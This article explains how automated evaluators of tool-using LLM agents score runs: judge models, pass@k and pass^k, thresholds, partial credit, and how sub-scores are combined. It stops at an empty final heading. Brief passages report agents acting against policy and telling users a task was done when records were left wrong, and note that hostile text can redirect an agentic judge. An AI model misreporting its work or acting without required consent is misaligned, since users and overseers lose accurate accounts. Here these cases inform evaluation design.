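# Transparency of automated LLM agent evaluation: metrics, judge models and score aggregation

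## How an automated evaluator turns an agent's run into a score

Automated evaluation of AI agents uses software instead of people to judge how well an agent carried out its tasks. An agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools. For example, it might look up a customer's record, read the result, issue a refund and then write to the customer. The agent runs inside a scaffold, the software that supplies the prompts and tools, feeds each result back to the model and ends the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a developers' guide from January 2026, points out that a score therefore measures the model and scaffold together.

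Each run produces a record called the trajectory, which contains the messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. The evaluator is everything that turns this record into a score. Its central part is the grader, a script or model that judges one run. The evaluator also includes the logging, the rule for what counts as a pass, and the code that combines many verdicts into a single score.

An evaluator can often grade a single answer by comparing it with a key. An agent's run is harder to grade, partly because an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and partly because the run changes things outside the text. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A task may also have several correct solutions, including some its designers didn't foresee. Anthropic's model Claude Opus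 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic says this solution served the customer better than the expected one.

According to *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of language models as graders of tool calls, an agent that calls tools has to pick the right ones, fill in their arguments properly, call them in an order that respects their dependencies and cover every part of the request. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, leaves agents out of the scope of its best-practice document because scaffold design, the configuration of the test environment and the agent's reliability need separate treatment. It still expects much of the document to apply to agents.

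### One booking request, from log to average

In an invented example, an airline tests its support agent on 100 requests. In one, a customer who bought a basic-economy ticket from Boston to Denver twenty hours ago wants to fly a day later. The airline's policy forbids changes to such tickets but allows a full refund within 24 hours of purchase. The agent looks up the reservation, explains the rule, gets the customer's consent, cancels the ticket and books a seat for the next day. But the booking tool adds a $35 checked bag unless the agent declines it, and the agent doesn't. The agent's closing message confirms the new flight but doesn't mention the bag.

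The first step is logging the run, which requires choosing what to keep. Developers often shorten tool results because the full text is long. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service conversations on τ²-bench and graded each in several ways. The language model used as a grader saw at most 600 characters of each tool result, and only the beginning and end of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. That limit removed text from 57 of the 120 conversations that Im also gave to human raters. Restoring the full text barely changed the grader's agreement with the human raters, but it could decide the grade in the Denver case, where the $35 charge appears only in the booking tool's result. A reader cannot tell from the final score how much of each run the grader saw.

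The grader then judges the run. A script that compares the database with the expected reservation detects one bag where there should be none. A language model that reads a shortened log reports a courteous conversation, a correct use of the refund rule and a confirmed flight. The developer chooses between a script and a model and, for a model, also chooses the version, the prompt and the rubric (the list of criteria to apply). A percentage does not show these choices or the kinds of failure that the grader could not detect.

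The pass criterion then turns the grade into a pass or a fail. Suppose a model does detect the bag and gives the run 4 points out of 5. That run passes if the pass mark is 4 and fails if it is 5. When a task has several graders, Anthropic says the criterion can require all of them to pass, require their weighted total to reach a threshold, or combine the two. The criterion also includes smaller conventions, such as how to count split verdicts. Im asked the model for two verdicts on each conversation and counted a split as a pass, which mattered little because only about 2% of the pairs were split. A reader who sees only the pass rate can't tell what the pass mark was or how many runs fell just on either side of it.

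Finally, an aggregation rule combines the verdicts into a score. If 62 of the airline's 100 runs pass, 30 fail, and 8 get no verdict because the grading model timed out, the pass rate is 62% of all runs but 67% of the runs with a verdict. To convert one figure to the other, a reader needs the graded fraction, which is the share of runs with a verdict (92% here). Both calculations also give an unwanted $35 bag the same weight as a cancellation that the policy forbids.

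### What each kind of grader needs to know

Native scoring is a benchmark's own rule-based grading. In τ²-bench, it compares the final database and a list of required actions with a reference solution for each task. Coding benchmarks often run tests on the agent's code instead. This method needs a complete reference and access to the end state. It ignores how politely the agent writes and gives the same result every time, but errors in the reference can make its scores wrong. On its page for *τ-bench (airline, original)*, the predecessor of τ²-bench, Princeton warns of known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since included users' corrections in a newer release.

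A rule can also work with much less information. Im tried a check that uses only whether a task calls for any change to the database and whether a change took place. In one of Im's conversations, the agent cancelled a reservation against the policy. Native scoring and Im's check both failed the run, but the language model, given a smooth conversation, passed it. Im's check would also pass the Denver run, because the task calls for a booking and the agent made one. It cannot check the contents of the booking.

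An airline with real customers has no reference solution for each request. This is the usual reason for turning to an LLM judge, a language model with a prompt that tells it to grade an answer or a trajectory. The particular model and version is the judge model. The judge needs a readable record and some statement of what counts as good, and developers may add the company's policy or a reference answer. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the arrangement as

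$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

where x is the thing under evaluation, C is the context that comes with it and ŷ is the verdict. Nothing outside x and C can affect the result, except what the model already knows from its training. If the log omits the $35 bag, rewording the prompt won't bring it back.

The use of LLMs as judges comes from chatbot grading. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) collected six models' answers to 80 two-part questions and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers they preferred. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was given the same choice. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. The finding that GPT-4 matched human agreement, at over 80%, became the standard argument for LLM judges, which cost far less than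 people and give reasons for their verdicts.

The same study also tested GPT-4 as a judge of math answers. With a plain prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When Zheng and colleagues had it solve the problem separately first and then added that solution to the prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. The sample is tiny, but the judge model was the same throughout, and the information in its prompt changed.

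The use of LLM judges spread from chat to company products and then to agents. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented commercial systems that rely on them. According to *AgentJudgeBench*, the move to tool-using agents went ahead without a basic check of how reliable the judges are there. GPT-4's agreement with people in chat can't replace that check, because it was about which of two texts was better, whereas judging an agent often means deciding whether something happened. In Im's runs, the judge's verdict on task success matched the human label in only 58% of conversations.

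An agentic judge is meant to close this gap by collecting evidence itself. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge et al., 2025) introduced the idea with a benchmark of 55 programming tasks split into 365 requirements, and reported that its judge was about as reliable as its human evaluators. A survey by You et al. describes the process as a loop. The judge starts with the record of the run, chooses a check, gets the result, and then either chooses another check or gives its verdict. For the Denver booking, it might query the reservation, see that it includes a bag, search the conversation for a request for one, find none and fail the run. The survey's definition excludes polling several copies of a model and counting their votes, because no copy checks anything new. Among 34 tool-using judges that You et al. coded by hand, running code and searching were the most common ways of getting evidence.

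An agentic judge needs permissions, a budget and access to the environment as the agent left it. If a later run has altered the same database, the judge will inspect the wrong evidence. You et al. list further problems: the judge may check the wrong claim or misread a tool's output, hostile text in the material can redirect it, and its own actions may have side effects. It also costs more and takes longer. Because the judge has its own scaffold, a reader would need to know about that scaffold as well as the agent's to interpret the score.

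It is not settled whether the extra work produces better verdicts. You et al. compared five agentic judges with three models that reason about an answer but do not seek outside evidence. On RM-Bench, which asks a judge to pick the better of two answers, one agentic judge scored 83.7% and the other four between 50.2% and 66.9%, against 70.4% to 73.9% for the models without tools. On JudgeBench, a similar test, the best agentic judge scored 66.7% and the best model without tools 67.7%. Both are weak tests of agentic judges, which are meant to look things up in the environment, because a fixed pair of answers has no database to query. *AJ-Bench* (2026) is an attempt at a fairer test, with tasks that a judge must inspect the environment to answer.

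### Reliability, validity and agreement beyond chance

Reliability is how consistently a grader gives the same result on repeated measurements, and validity is how well a score measures what its publisher claims it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid, and LLM judges can have a similar problem. Im's judge repeated its verdict on 98.2% of conversations but agreed with native scoring on 56.2%. Random variation cannot explain a gap that wide, so the two graders differ systematically, although this comparison alone does not show which is wrong.

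Norman and colleagues found a sharper case among 21 judge models that chose between pairs of answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeating its verdicts. But when each pair was shown in both orders, its rate of choosing the answer in a given position was 19 percentage points away from an even split. High repeatability doesn't show that a judge is assessing quality, because a judge that always picked the first answer would also repeat its verdicts perfectly.

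Some reliability statistics reflect the responses being scored rather than the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports an example with KR-20, a coefficient from educational testing that measures how consistent the items of a test are with one another. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts without any scoring error. Because the value depended almost entirely on the set of responses, it could not be used as a measure of the judge's reliability.

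To study validity, researchers need something to compare the verdicts with, and they mostly use human labels. A grader can then go wrong in two ways. A false pass is a failed run that the grader counts as a success, and a false fail is a successful run that it counts as a failure. Here are invented figures for 100 runs:

| | People: success | People: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 76 | 14 | 90 |
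| Grader: fail | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of runs on which the grader and people agree, 82 of 100 (76 shared passes and 6 shared failures), or 82%. Precision is the share of the grader's passes that people also call successes, 76 of 90, or 84%. Recall is the share of real successes that the grader passes, 76 of 80, or 95%. Despite these seemingly good figures, the grader caught only 6 of the 20 failures and reported a pass rate of 90% where people found 80%. Formulas can partly correct this error if someone has measured it. Authors use "false-pass rate" for false passes as a share of either all runs (14 of 100, or 14%) or failed runs (14 of 20, or 70%). Im's rates are shares of all conversations.

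Accuracy flatters a grader when most runs succeed. A script that passed everything would score 80% on these runs without looking at any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of runs on which the grader and people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each side passes a run. In the table, people pass 80% of runs and the grader passes 90%. By chance, both would pass 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of runs and both would fail 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so p_e is 0.74. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the script that passes everything would get.

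Applied to the founding result on chatbots, GPT-4's 85% agreement with people, the same correction gives 0.70, because that figure leaves out ties and chance alone would produce 50% agreement. With ties included, agreement was 66% against a chance rate of 33%, which gives 0.49. GPT-4 still compares well with people, since two humans agree with each other slightly less, at 0.62 without ties and 0.45 with them. Norman and colleagues warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, but their percentage leaves out ties and their kappa apparently includes them. Part of the drop comes from that mismatch, since 85% agreement with ties included, against a chance rate of one third, would give about 0.78.

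Human labels need the same treatment. Im's two raters worked from the same policy document and agreed on whether the agent had complied with it in 74.2% of conversations. Both rated most conversations compliant, so they would have agreed on about 63% by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.306.

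## What metric definitions and pass criteria do to a score

Even if every verdict is correct, the same set of runs can produce very different scores, because "success rate" has several meanings. Suppose the airline tries its agent four times on each of ten requests. The agent succeeds in all four tries on three requests, in three tries on another three, in two tries on three more and in one try on the last. The airline could accurately report a success rate of 70% (the agent succeeded in 28 of 40 runs), 100% (it solved every request at least once) or 30% (it solved three of the ten requests every time).

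### Several tries at the same task

The 100% in this example is a pass@4 and the 30% is a pass^4. Pass@k ("pass at k") is the chance that at least one of k tries at a task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If an agent passes a task with probability p = 0.7 on each independent try, the chance of four failures in a row is 0.3⁴, or about 0.008, so pass@4 is about 0.99. The chance of four successes in a row, pass^4, is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. With a single try, both metrics equal p, and most papers call that figure pass@1.

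Researchers first used pass@k for code generation, where a programmer with good tests can generate many attempts and keep the one that works, so a single success is enough. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k because they thought customer service needed a different measure. An airline usually can't tell which of four bookings is the right one, and the agent has already made all four. A high pass@k is therefore useful only to someone who can recognise the successful attempt and discard the rest.

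Nobody knows p in advance, so evaluators run each task n times, count the c successes and estimate both metrics:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The first formula gives the share of those groups that contain at least one success, and the second gives the share that contain only successes. If an agent solves a task in three runs out of four, there are six possible pairs of runs. All six contain at least one success and three contain only successes, so the estimated pass@2 is 1 and the estimated pass^2 is 0.5. Evaluators then average these estimates over all tasks.

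The estimates become erratic when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026), a simulation for testing agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight trials is all successes, so the estimated pass^8 is 2.2%, while the estimated pass@8 is 100%. *AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but that treats a rough estimate as a known probability. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The estimator averages 17% over many repetitions of the ten trials, but a single set of ten gives 2.2% for eight successes, 20% for nine and 100% for ten. Using the observed success rate as p in p^k gives steadier estimates, but they are too high on average, at about 29% in this case instead of 17%. A pass^8 from ten trials is therefore informative only when averaged over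 many tasks.

Both estimators also assume that the order of the trials doesn't matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this holds when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. If the agent's first try refunds the customer's ticket and nobody resets the database, the second try is a different task.

A mean success rate does not determine pass^k, which also depends on how successes are spread over tasks. If an agent always solves one task (p = 1.0) and solves another 40% of the time (p = 0.4), its mean is 0.7, as before, but its pass^4 is (1 + 0.4⁴)/2, or 0.51. That is more than twice the 0.24 of an agent with p = 0.7 on both tasks. Its pass@4 is slightly lower, at 0.94 compared with 0.99.

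Real agents show the same pattern. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. A script grades each attempt by running tests. One agent had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. With a 34.4% chance of success on every task, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 0.5%. So the agent must have solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

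The choice of metric matters most when buyers compare models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 tries at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, solved 89% of the tasks at least once, 52% on an average try and 11% in all 20 tries. Claude Opus 5 solved 66.5% on an average try and 47.5% in all 20. A buyer who compared Qwen's 89% with Claude's 66.5% would choose the far less dependable model. Even when two models are compared on the same metric, the size of the lead can depend on which metric is used. Claude Opus 5 was 9 points ahead of Kimi-K3, another open model, on the average try and 30 points ahead on success in all 20.

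Pass@1 can mean the score from one run per task or the average over many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues observe that papers too often base it on a single run and too rarely give the number of runs. In their experiment, an agent's best and worst single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Scores still varied at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random. A lead of two or three points in a comparison of single runs may therefore be due to chance.

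### Partial credit and all-criteria scoring

One run can also receive different scores when a task has several requirements. Under full completion, a run earns 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Partial credit gives it the share of requirements that it meets, and a rubric may give some requirements more weight than others. If r₁ to r_m are the verdicts on m equally weighted criteria, each 0 or 1, the two basic scores are

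$$S_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i, \qquad S_{\text{all}} = \prod_{i=1}^{m} r_i$$

An agent that meets each of ten independent criteria 90% of the time has an average score of 0.90 and an all-criteria pass rate of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. If the criteria aren't independent, the same average can come with a pass rate as high as 0.90, when all the failures fall in the same tenth of the runs, or as low as zero, when every run misses exactly one criterion. A reader who knows only the average score can't rule out either case.

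*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored the same runs on 842 professional tasks both by average score on the criteria and by the share of tasks on which a model met every criterion. A language model checked each criterion. On the criteria for the finished work, eight models averaged between 70.0% and 85.7%, but they met every criterion on only 12.6% to 40.9% of tasks. Some ranks also differed between the two scores. Gemini 3.6 Flash was ahead of Kimi K2.6 on the average score (79.2% against 78.1%) but behind it on the all-criteria score (18.4% against 20.1%).

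The all-criteria scores are more widely spread than the averages, but multiplication alone would widen the spread about as much. With six independent criteria per task, an average of 85.7% would become an all-criteria rate of 40%, and 70.0% would become 12%, which are close to the reported figures. The wider spread is therefore not evidence of a further weakness that the average missed, although Li, Zhou and colleagues take it to mean that the true gap between models lies in meeting all requirements at once.

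The best argument for all-or-nothing scoring is that users need the whole task done. Li, Zhou and colleagues write that every unmet constraint forces a person to step in. Partial credit can even reward harm. An agent that cancels a customer's ticket but fails to book the new flight could earn half the points, even though the customer would have been better off if it had done nothing. Binary criteria are also easier to check. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a solution can only be right or wrong, a benchmark's developers can look at each one and tighten the tests wherever a wrong one passed. With a rubric, two working solutions can earn different scores, so the developers must also check that the better one scores higher.

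Graded scores are most useful when full success is rare. Suppose a developer wants to detect an improvement from 60% to 62% on each of ten independent criteria. The share of runs that meet all ten is below 1% both before and after, and detecting the change in it takes roughly 20 times as many runs as detecting the change in the average score. For an improvement from 90% to 92%, it takes only about 1.5 times as many. A graded score also records which requirements the agent missed, so the developer knows what to fix. A benchmark can report both scores, as *SkillForgeBench* does. Reporting the verdict on each criterion is better still, because readers can compute either score from the verdicts but cannot recover the verdicts from a pass rate.

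### Where the pass mark lies

A threshold turns a graded scale into pass or fail. Suppose an LLM judge grades 100 runs from 1 to 5, with these invented results:

| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 5 | 10 | 30 | 45 | 10 |

The pass rate is 85% with a pass mark of 3, 55% with a pass mark of 4 and 10% with a pass mark of 5. The mean grade is 3.45 whichever mark is used. With a pass mark of 4, a run graded 3 counts the same as a run graded 1, so an update that raised every 1 to a 3 wouldn't change the pass rate.

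The opposite can happen when many scores lie close to the threshold, because a small change then carries many runs across it. If scores between 0 and 1 follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the pass mark is 0.80, raising the mean from 0.78 to 0.82 lifts the pass rate from 34% to 66%. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the same improvement lifts the pass rate only from 46% to 54%. A slightly more lenient judge has the same effect as a slightly better agent, and readers can't tell the two apart from the pass rate alone. A histogram of the scores would at least show how many runs were close to the pass mark.

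Pass rates from human review also depend on the cut-off. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. On average, the maintainers rated these changes about 90% of the way to being ready to merge into the project's code. About 85% of the changes scored at least 80% on that scale, but the maintainers said they would merge only 68%.

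### From passing tests to merging the change

METR collected those ratings as a baseline for a larger comparison. SWE-bench Verified counts a code change as a success if it passes the tests. METR had the same maintainers review 296 AI-written changes to three projects without telling them who had written each one. Most of the changes had passed the tests, and METR counted those that failed as rejected. The share that the maintainers would merge was about 35 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. The gap shrank to 24 points when METR allowed for the maintainers' strictness by expressing each rate as a percentage of the rate for human-written changes. Both measurements used the same code, so the whole gap comes from replacing the tests with a maintainer's decision.

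Maintainers rejected some changes for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because the code didn't fix the problem. METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to a review, which human developers can normally do. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ in size for current models. The result was similar when METR counted a change as a success if maintainers rated it more than 80% ready, so it doesn't depend on how strict maintainers were in a yes-or-no decision.

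Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark around whether a maintainer would merge a change. For the first version, from June 2026, maintainers wrote criteria for tasks from their own projects and marked as blockers the ones a solution must meet to be merged. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other solution is scored by the weighted share of all criteria it meets, including lesser ones such as readability.

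One task calls for a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program's output is correct, so a benchmark that only compared output would pass the solution. But it fails a blocker, because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of the warning.

FrontierCode also guards against criteria that are too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that developers write a project's tests to check one specific change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. For complex tasks, Cognition has a language model adapt the tests to the names and wording the agent chose, then runs them as usual. This reduces the number of valid solutions that fail, but the language model's edits become part of the pass criterion.

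With Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, the standard went up. Tasks have 43% more blocking criteria, and the new version puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the agent should infer without being told. If the request describes a bug in one part of the code, for example, the agent should also fix the same bug in a parallel part. Cognition published scores on the new version next to those on version 1.1, including these:

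| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth among the eight models that Cognition listed. These drops can't be attributed entirely to the stricter criteria, because the tasks changed as well. The reference solutions in version 2.0 alter 67% more files and 89% more lines of code. Separating the two effects would require grading the same solutions under both sets of criteria, much as METR did.

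Claude's score is 45.5%, but the share of its changes that a maintainer would merge is at least that high and may be much higher, because a solution that clears every blocker can still lose points on the lesser criteria. If 60% of solutions passed and those solutions earned 0.76 on average, the score would be about 46%. Lu and colleagues defined the pass rate and the score as separate metrics for the first version, but Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page charts only the score. Cognition shows each model at the reasoning effort that gave it the best result, so a customer who uses another setting should expect a lower score. These choices also affect other rankings. For instance, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists FrontierCode 2.0 as one of two coding tests in the company's index of AI models.

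### What the agent achieved and how it got there

Outcome metrics measure the result of a run, such as the final state of a database or a finished document. Process metrics measure the steps that led to that result: whether the agent chose the right tools, filled in the right parameters and followed the policy, and how many steps it took.

A run can pass a check of its outcome even if the agent didn't follow the required process. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to return a water bottle, and the policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before starting the return. If the agent processes the correct return without asking, the database ends up in the correct state and the run passes, though a check of policy compliance would fail it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this case and say that a pass under their rule may be necessary but not sufficient for real success.

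In the Denver booking, by contrast, the run would pass on a metric of tool choice or policy compliance but fails on outcome because of the unwanted $35 bag. Li, Ko and colleagues found similar cases in their business tasks. On average across models, in about 10% of failed runs the agent successfully changed a record but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while telling the user that everything was done.

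Outcome metrics accept any valid route. A process metric that compares the run with one reference sequence of tool calls will fail an agent that finds a different correct sequence. For this reason, Li, Ko and colleagues dropped tasks whose checks depended on the sequence of calls. But some requirements, such as getting consent or making a safety check before acting, can't be checked from the final state, so an evaluator has to examine the trajectory.

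Comparisons between process and outcome scores also depend on the scoring rule. On *SkillForgeBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 met 87.9% of the process criteria and 85.7% of the criteria for the finished work. But it met all the process criteria on only 27.7% of tasks, compared with 40.9% for the finished work. This reversal could occur because the list of process criteria is longer, or because process failures are spread across more tasks.

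A step count means little without the outcome, because an agent that gives up immediately takes the fewest steps. In *SkillForgeBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 15.5 steps and met every criterion for the finished work on 28.5% of tasks, while Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 47.0 steps and did so on 18.4%. Cost per success combines effort and outcome, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* stresses that the cost must include failed attempts, recovery and human review. An agent that costs $1 per run and succeeds 70% of the time costs $1.43 per success, excluding human review.

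### What a reproducible definition contains

To reproduce a success rate, another team needs to know whether a figure such as 70% is a share of runs, tasks or criteria. It also needs the number of tries on each task, the rule for combining their results, the criterion for success and, if the grader uses a scale, the passing threshold.

The definition must also cover runs that don't end normally. Counting timeouts as failures gives a lower score than leaving them out. A refusal counts as a failure if the agent should have helped and as correct if the policy forbids the request. Epoch AI notes that FrontierCode 1.1 gives zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet, such as looking up a published solution. Li, Ko and colleagues removed whole tasks on which conversations repeatedly failed to end. Counting those tasks as failures would have lowered the scores.

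For the airline, a workable definition might be:

- The success rate is the share of 100 requests that the agent completes in a single try.
- A run succeeds if the final reservation matches the reference and the judge gives at least 4 points out of 5 for policy compliance.
- A run that takes longer than ten minutes is a failure, and a refusal is a success only if the policy forbids the request.
- If the judge returns no verdict, a member of staff grades the run.

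To reproduce a score, a second team has to recreate the runs as well as count the results the same way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording the task, trial, software versions, budget, run length, how the run ended and the full scaffold configuration. If the airline's success rate drops from 70% to 64% after an update, that record can show whether the time limit or the agent's prompt changed along with the model.

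## How sub-scores are combined into an overall result

An airline choosing between two support agents will usually have several scores for each, such as how often it books correctly, how well it follows policy and how customers rate its tone. To rank the agents, the airline needs a rule that combines these sub-scores into one number. Two reasonable rules can rank the agents in opposite orders, even when everyone agrees on the sub-scores.

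### Arithmetic and geometric means

The most common rule is the weighted arithmetic mean, A, which multiplies each sub-score x_j by a weight w_j and adds up the results. The geometric mean, G, multiplies the sub-scores together and uses the weights as exponents:

$$A = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j, \qquad G = \prod_{j=1}^{n} x_j^{\,w_j}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j = 1$$

Suppose one agent scores 0.9 for correct bookings, 0.9 for tone and 0.2 for policy compliance, while another scores 0.65 on all three. With equal weights, the first agent ranks higher by arithmetic mean (0.67 vs. 0.65) but lower by geometric mean (0.55 vs. 0.65).

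The reversal happens because the two means differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness. People who build indices of national wellbeing have the same problem: can a high income offset poor health? In a review of their methods, da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, place both means in one family:

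$$M_p = \left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, where a point gained on tone always makes up for a point lost on policy compliance. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, where the uneven agent would need to gain about 4.5 points on tone (0.9 divided by 0.2) to make up for one point lost on policy. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest sub-score.

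Small changes in how the scores are combined remove the uneven agent's lead. It disappears if p drops below about 0.84, which is still close to the arithmetic mean, or if the airline keeps the arithmetic mean but raises the weight on policy compliance from 33% to 36%.

Arithmetic and geometric means are both widely used to combine sub-scores. The United Nations' Human Development Index uses a geometric mean, and the OECD's Better Life Index uses an arithmetic one. The geometric mean has a practical drawback for evaluating agents, because a single zero makes the overall score zero, and on a small benchmark a zero can occur by chance. An agent that solves 20% of tasks in the long run will fail every task in a set of ten about one time in nine.

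### Tasks, benchmarks and gates

When the sub-scores come from benchmarks of different sizes, the airline must also decide whether to average over tasks or over benchmarks. Here are two invented agents:

| | Benchmark with 300 tasks | Benchmark with 50 tasks | Average over tasks | Average over benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 60% | 20% | 54% | 40% |
| Agent D | 50% | 40% | 49% | 45% |

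Averaging over tasks gives the larger benchmark 86% of the weight. That makes sense if the tasks reflect the mix of requests the agent will get, because the average then estimates the agent's success rate in use. But if a benchmark is large only because its tasks were easy to write, its size is a poor reason to give it more weight.

Many composite scores weight benchmarks without regard to how many tasks each one contains. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, gives 10% of its weight to 40 physics problems from a benchmark called CritPt and 15% to 3,000 factual questions. One physics problem therefore counts as much as 50 factual questions.

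Some failures are bad enough that no average should make up for them. A gate handles these by multiplying the total by g, which is 0 if the agent fails a critical criterion and 1 otherwise:

$$S = g \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j$$

FrontierCode's blockers work this way, and all-criteria scoring is the extreme case in which every criterion is a gate. Artificial Analysis also uses a gate in AutomationBench-AA, its version of a test in which agents carry out office workflows across simulated apps. Each check is either an objective the agent must achieve or a guardrail, a condition that holds at the start and that the agent must not break. The score for a task is the share of objectives met, or zero if the agent breaks any guardrail. An agent that meets 90% of the objectives on every task but breaks a guardrail on a quarter of the tasks would score 67.5%, less than the 70% for an agent that meets 70%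 of the objectives on every task and breaks no guardrails.

A gate's effect depends on whether it applies to each task or to the whole benchmark. If one broken guardrail set the whole benchmark score to zero, almost every agent would score zero on AutomationBench-AA's 657 tasks. A task-level gate still treats all violations alike, and it gives an agent that does nothing the same zero as one that emails a customer's data to a stranger.

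### Normalisation as a hidden weight

Sub-scores often come in different units, such as percentages, dollars and minutes, so evaluators convert them to a common scale before averaging. A standard method, min-max normalisation, sets the worst observed value to 0 and the best to 1:

$$x^{\text{norm}} = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

*The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) uses this formula to score how efficiently 39 organisations spend money on AI models. The formula divides each difference by the metric's range, so a raw point on a metric with weight w adds w/(x_max − x_min) to the total. Halving a metric's range therefore has the same effect on the ranking as doubling its weight.

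If the range comes from the competitors themselves, a newcomer can change the weights. In this invented example, two benchmarks have equal weight, and agent S joins after the other three:

| Agent | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Total before S joins | Total after S joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 50 | 0.700 | 0.885 |
| Q | 70 | 65 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| R | 40 | 40 | 0.000 | 0.308 |
| S | 50 | 0 | | 0.125 |

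Agent S's score of zero widens the range of scores on benchmark 2 from 25 points to 65. Agent Q's 15-point lead on that benchmark shrinks from 0.6 to about 0.23 on the common scale, and P overtakes Q overall although neither agent's results have changed.

A fixed range prevents this, but someone has to choose the range. The largest knowledge-work test in the Intelligence Index, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess that is based on a model's wins and losses against other models. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. At a weight of 15%, a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double this to 1.5 points without changing the published weight.

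The choice of tasks can have a similar effect without any conversion. Artificial Analysis cut CritPt from 70 problems to 40 by dropping the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. If two models both solve those 30, a 10-point gap between them on the full set becomes 17.5 points on the remaining 40. The benchmark kept its 10% weight, but its influence on the order of the leading models rose by three quarters. Conversely, once a benchmark becomes so easy that every model scores between 97% and 98%, it has almost no influence on the ranking, whatever its weight.

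### Ranks, win rates and Arrow's theorem

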